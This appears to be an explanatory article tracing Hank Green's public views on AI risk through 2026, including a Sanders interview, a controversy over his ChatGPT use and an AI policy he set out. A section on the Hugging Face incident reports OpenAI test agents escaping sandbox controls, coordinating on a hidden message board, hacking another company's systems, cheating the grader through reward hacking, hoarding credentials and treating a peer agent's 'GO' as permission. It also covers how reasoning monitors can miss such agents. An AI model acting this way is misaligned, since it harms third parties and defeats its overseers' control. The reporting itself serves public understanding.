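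### The conversation with Bernie Sanders

Green also interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont in a video called "Hank and Bernie talk about AI (for real)", which appeared by April 2026. Sanders had already said publicly that knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the halt as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" and quotes Sanders as saying that a handful of billionaires should not decide humanity's future.

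About eight minutes into the interview, a speaker says people should figure out how to use AI to benefit humanity, "not to wipe it out", and blames Congress's slowness on the AI industry's money and political power. PolitiQuote's *Bernie Sanders*, an automatic index of politicians' statements, attributes the whole passage to Sanders, but the software has probably combined the two men's words. The passage ends with "you bring up benefit" and a remark that "you" don't get enough credit for this, which sounds like Green replying. If so, Green was steering the conversation toward how AI could help people, which would fit his optimism.

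It isn't clear which policies Green favored in the interview, and hosting Sanders isn't evidence that he wanted the moratorium on data center construction. The two men agreed about the danger of concentrated power, but a moratorium might not reduce that danger, because it would protect companies that already have data centers from competitors that don't. It would also slow the race toward superintelligence and could ease the pressure on electricity prices.

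### "It's silly to think AI would kill us"

In an April 2026 statement to The Washington Post, which The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted in part, Green said that he took all the views he had aired seriously. On whether AI would kill people, he wrote, "Me, personally, I dunno." He leaned toward calling the idea "silly", but added that he was "a very optimistic person" and that the technology was "very weird".

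A person can consistently air a warning they think is probably wrong. A forecaster who gives a hurricane a 10 percent chance of hitting a town expects it to miss, but still tells people to board up their windows. Green gave no number, but someone who leans one way usually allows a fair chance of being wrong. A safety researcher who commented on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* took a similar position. The researcher agreed with Newport that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it isn't imminent, but "strenuously" denied that this was a reason to stop discussing superintelligence.

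The word "silly" doesn't fit, because people use it for ideas they think hardly deserve a hearing, and Green had given this one an hour. The rest of the Post's quotation softens the word, since Green pointed to his own temperament rather than to a mistake in Soares's reasoning. People do this when they suspect that their opinion owes more to mood than to evidence, and someone with that suspicion has good reason to let the pessimists speak for themselves.

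A critic could object that this reasoning would justify airtime for any prediction of doom, if the predicted harm was terrible enough. The Post reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That is a fair objection to anyone who says the end is near, but a danger can be real without being imminent, and some of the field's most distinguished researchers take this one seriously, which is true of few predictions of doom.

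Warnings can also do harm. Newport and Zitron complained that the media amplify fears about AI without offering solutions, which leaves people anxious and no better prepared. Competition for views makes this worse. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators that one of his videos had flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But one attack is little evidence of how such warnings affect ordinary viewers, and OpenAI has an interest in blaming its critics.

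These drawbacks are a better reason for candor than for silence. Viewers who trust Green would want to know, as they hear the warning, that he doubts it. He came close to telling them in "This Is Going to Be Very Messy" when he said he was more afraid of the companies. The SciShow episode directed its viewers to ControlAI.

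## What Green said after the dispute over his own use of AI

Three months after Green told The Washington Post that he leaned toward thinking the idea that AI would kill us was "silly", viewers suspected that a chatbot had written one of his lines. In his apology, he made some of his bluntest remarks about the AI industry, but he did not mention extinction in the parts that the press quoted.

### The disputed line and the apology

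The dispute began on 22 July 2026 with a video about stars. An AI-generated graphic in the video showed how a sphere's volume grows with its radius, but the math was wrong. According to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy*, Green apologized, said he had found the image online while in a rush, and cut that part of the video.

A week later he posted an "Ask Hank Anything" episode with another creator, SoupyTime, as his guest. In a cutaway to "future Hank", he said, "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback", then called words a human invention. Pearl (2026) notes in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that chatbots say this sort of thing all the time when a user corrects them. Many viewers concluded that Green had pasted a chatbot's reply into his script and read it aloud.

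Green said the line was an ad-lib addressed to SoupyTime. But in a post on X that he later deleted, he admitted that he had used ChatGPT to research the video and that the result had an "AI feel". "I was relying too much on generated notes," he wrote, as quoted in *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI* (Lindsay, 2026).

His denial may well be true. Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* accepts it, and a stock phrase can't prove where a sentence came from. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that people who rely on AI to help them write start to talk like it. So Green could have improvised the line and still picked up the phrasing from ChatGPT.

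By 1 August he had posted a long apology on Reddit. He wrote that he was "mortified" and had been "relying too heavily on AI as a research aid". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’*, reports that he said he would pause hankschannel and two daily word games, SMUSH and 4×3, but Pearl reports that he was pausing only the games and would update the channel less often.

On 7 August he set out a personal AI policy on vlogbrothers. Its five rules, as UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, lists them, say that:

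- no language model will write, edit or outline any part of a script;
- a human will always come up with a video's thesis;
- AI will not generate images or music, and he will try to remove any that get in by accident;
- he will never trust a language model's output as a source;
- educational videos will link to primary sources.

He also thought every creator should publish such a policy, according to Future Tools' *What Do I Lose If I Give This to AI?*.

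The rule about scripts changed little, since Green had already told Digiday that any words by ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy". The rule about sources limits his habit of asking a chatbot to explain difficult paragraphs in scientific papers. He can presumably still ask, but he has to check the answer against something else.

The rules allow him to use a chatbot to find papers, although he blamed that use in his apology. He found it very useful because it quickly gave him papers he hadn't known existed, but he thought it had hurt his work by taking away his freedom to find his own ways "into and around a topic". Checking sources wouldn't fix this, because even a list of real, accurately described papers reflects the question he thought to ask. Following footnotes may show a researcher that a different question would have been better.

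Lindsay argues that Green's real problem was overwork. Green had written of the dopamine he got from language models and from "doing more and more and more and more", and Lindsay emphasizes the second. Some headlines called the problem an AI addiction, a term Green hadn't used. The two explanations are compatible, though, because Green had taken on too much and ChatGPT let him keep going for longer than he could have without it. As the journalist Matthew Zeitlin remarked in Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026), Green was getting the productivity gains that AI companies advertise.

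### What the apology adds to his view of risk

Green told his readers that he was "not a pure AI-hater", and his record supports this. Earlier in 2026 he had made a video about building an app with Anthropic's Claude. The app let people find photographs from the Artemis moon mission by the point in the flight when the crew took them. According to Future Tools, hardly anyone complained.

Green thought his enthusiasm gave his criticisms more weight. He made three in the longest published extract from the apology, which appears in *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There* (Donaldson, 2026). The way companies had trained their models "deeply disturbs me", he wrote, presumably meaning their use of other people's work, which had bothered him since at least 2024. The speed at which they were trying to consolidate economic power "should freak out everyone in the world". He also worried about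 the effect on the climate, which he called "our biggest problem". This emphasis on the climate is somewhat new. In "This Is Going to Be Very Messy", his main worry about AI's energy use was poor people's electricity bills.

He criticized corporate power most strongly, and he had also ranked it first among AI's dangers in that video. None of his three criticisms depends on anyone building a superintelligence. But this is poor evidence that he had dismissed the idea, because he was apologizing to fans for using ChatGPT, and discussing human extinction would have looked like changing the subject.

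The episode does relate to his fear that a few companies will narrow what people hear, because it suggests how this could happen even if chatbots flatter each user differently. If thousands of writers and teachers ask the same few models what to read on a subject, they may get similar reading lists. Their audiences would then get a narrower view of the subject, even if they never used a chatbot themselves. Green's personal channel alone has more than 3 million subscribers. Still, the evidence is Green's own impression of his work during a difficult week, and nobody has compared the videos he researched with ChatGPT to the ones he researched without it.

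He also wrote that he had "always believed that my audience is more likely to be right than I am", and much of that audience detests AI. This is some reason for caution about his later criticism of AI companies, since he knew it would be popular. But he had been making similar criticisms for months before the dispute.

### The Hugging Face hack

Green's next known comment on AI was about a July break-in, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Green wrote on Threads that he felt "very alone" in how he saw it. He said OpenAI had trained "super effective hacker bots" to act as if winning a hacking challenge were the only thing that mattered, then given them hacking tools, removed guardrails and left them "completely unsupervised for weeks". When the bots hacked things, he said, OpenAI dismissed it by saying that AIs "sometimes"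 go crazy. Birchler (2026) quoted the post in *The computer did what we told it to do. Eek!* on 23 October, but Green may have written it some time before.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' computers for solutions. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in gained them nothing, because the grader did not check this.

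Much of Green's description is accurate. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. When it later ran the test with public ChatGPT's safeguards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests. The agents were active from 8 July, but OpenAI's security staff did not notice until 19 July.

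"Completely unsupervised" is a slight overstatement. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the security staff dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July. But those staff didn't understand what the agents had been doing, which hardly reflects better on the company. The line about AIs going crazy is unfair to the August account, in which OpenAI lists its own failures and writes that the incident "should never have occurred". If Green posted before the account came out, he had less information.

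His account of the training is less accurate, because OpenAI didn't set out to make agents that cared only about winning a hacking contest. It used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at many kinds of task and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score. Training reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the hack. The habit was therefore partly in place before the hacking test started, and the "perpetual hacker story" that Green blamed can't fully explain it. The programmer Simon Willison had already suspected on 8 August that training was the key to what went wrong (Willison (2026)).

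People who worry about alignment could reply that Green has described an alignment failure rather than an alternative to the alignment explanation. In his account, a company rewarded winning and got agents that pursued it further than anyone wanted. A commenter quoted in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about alignment, called the hack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Green himself had reasoned this way about sycophancy.

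Birchler agreed with Green and went further, complaining that people were "ascribing malice to things that are just doing what we told them to do". But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of them recognized that the attack was probably unauthorized and went ahead anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted a "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical". The alignment problem is that an agent can do what its training rewarded without doing what anybody asked. The argument Soares made to Green doesn't require malice either.

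The hack is still far from what Soares fears. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read it much as Green did, and was somewhat reassured that the system hadn't developed a motive of its own and was "just trying to cheat on a test" (Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*), but he expected more incidents like it. OpenAI's account is slightly less reassuring, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted this behavior, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal.

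The main question is whether better precautions would also work on a much more capable system. Green's reading suggests that the hack was negligence, which a company can fix. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring after studying the same incident. The monitoring also relies on agents spelling out their plans in their written reasoning, as these did. Soares has in mind a system that understands it is being watched, and such a system might not reveal its plans there.

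Even if Green is entirely right about who was to blame, his reading isn't reassuring about superintelligence. It implies that a leading AI company built agents that were very good at hacking, removed their restraints and didn't watch them properly. If so, there is good reason to doubt that the company would be careful with something far more dangerous. Green's 2023 mongoose story had a similar moral, since the planters were at fault and not the animals.

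### The public debate of autumn 2026

In September the possibility of extinction became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that the post had more than 110 million views within days. On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders's office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

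Green has made no known public comment on the extinction warnings, the calls that autumn to slow AI development or the Sanders bill. He would have been an obvious person to ask, because he had interviewed both Sanders and Soares and presented an episode for ControlAI, which wants much the same ban. He may have discussed all of it in a video or podcast that nobody wrote about. He may also have preferred to stay out of arguments about AI after that summer's dispute over his own use of it, or have been making fewer videos, as he had promised.

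Green still made some public comments. In October, Birchler quoted a video Green had made about Theranos, the company that faked its blood tests. In it, Green said that people who are convinced everything is terrible become "the marks for con artists".
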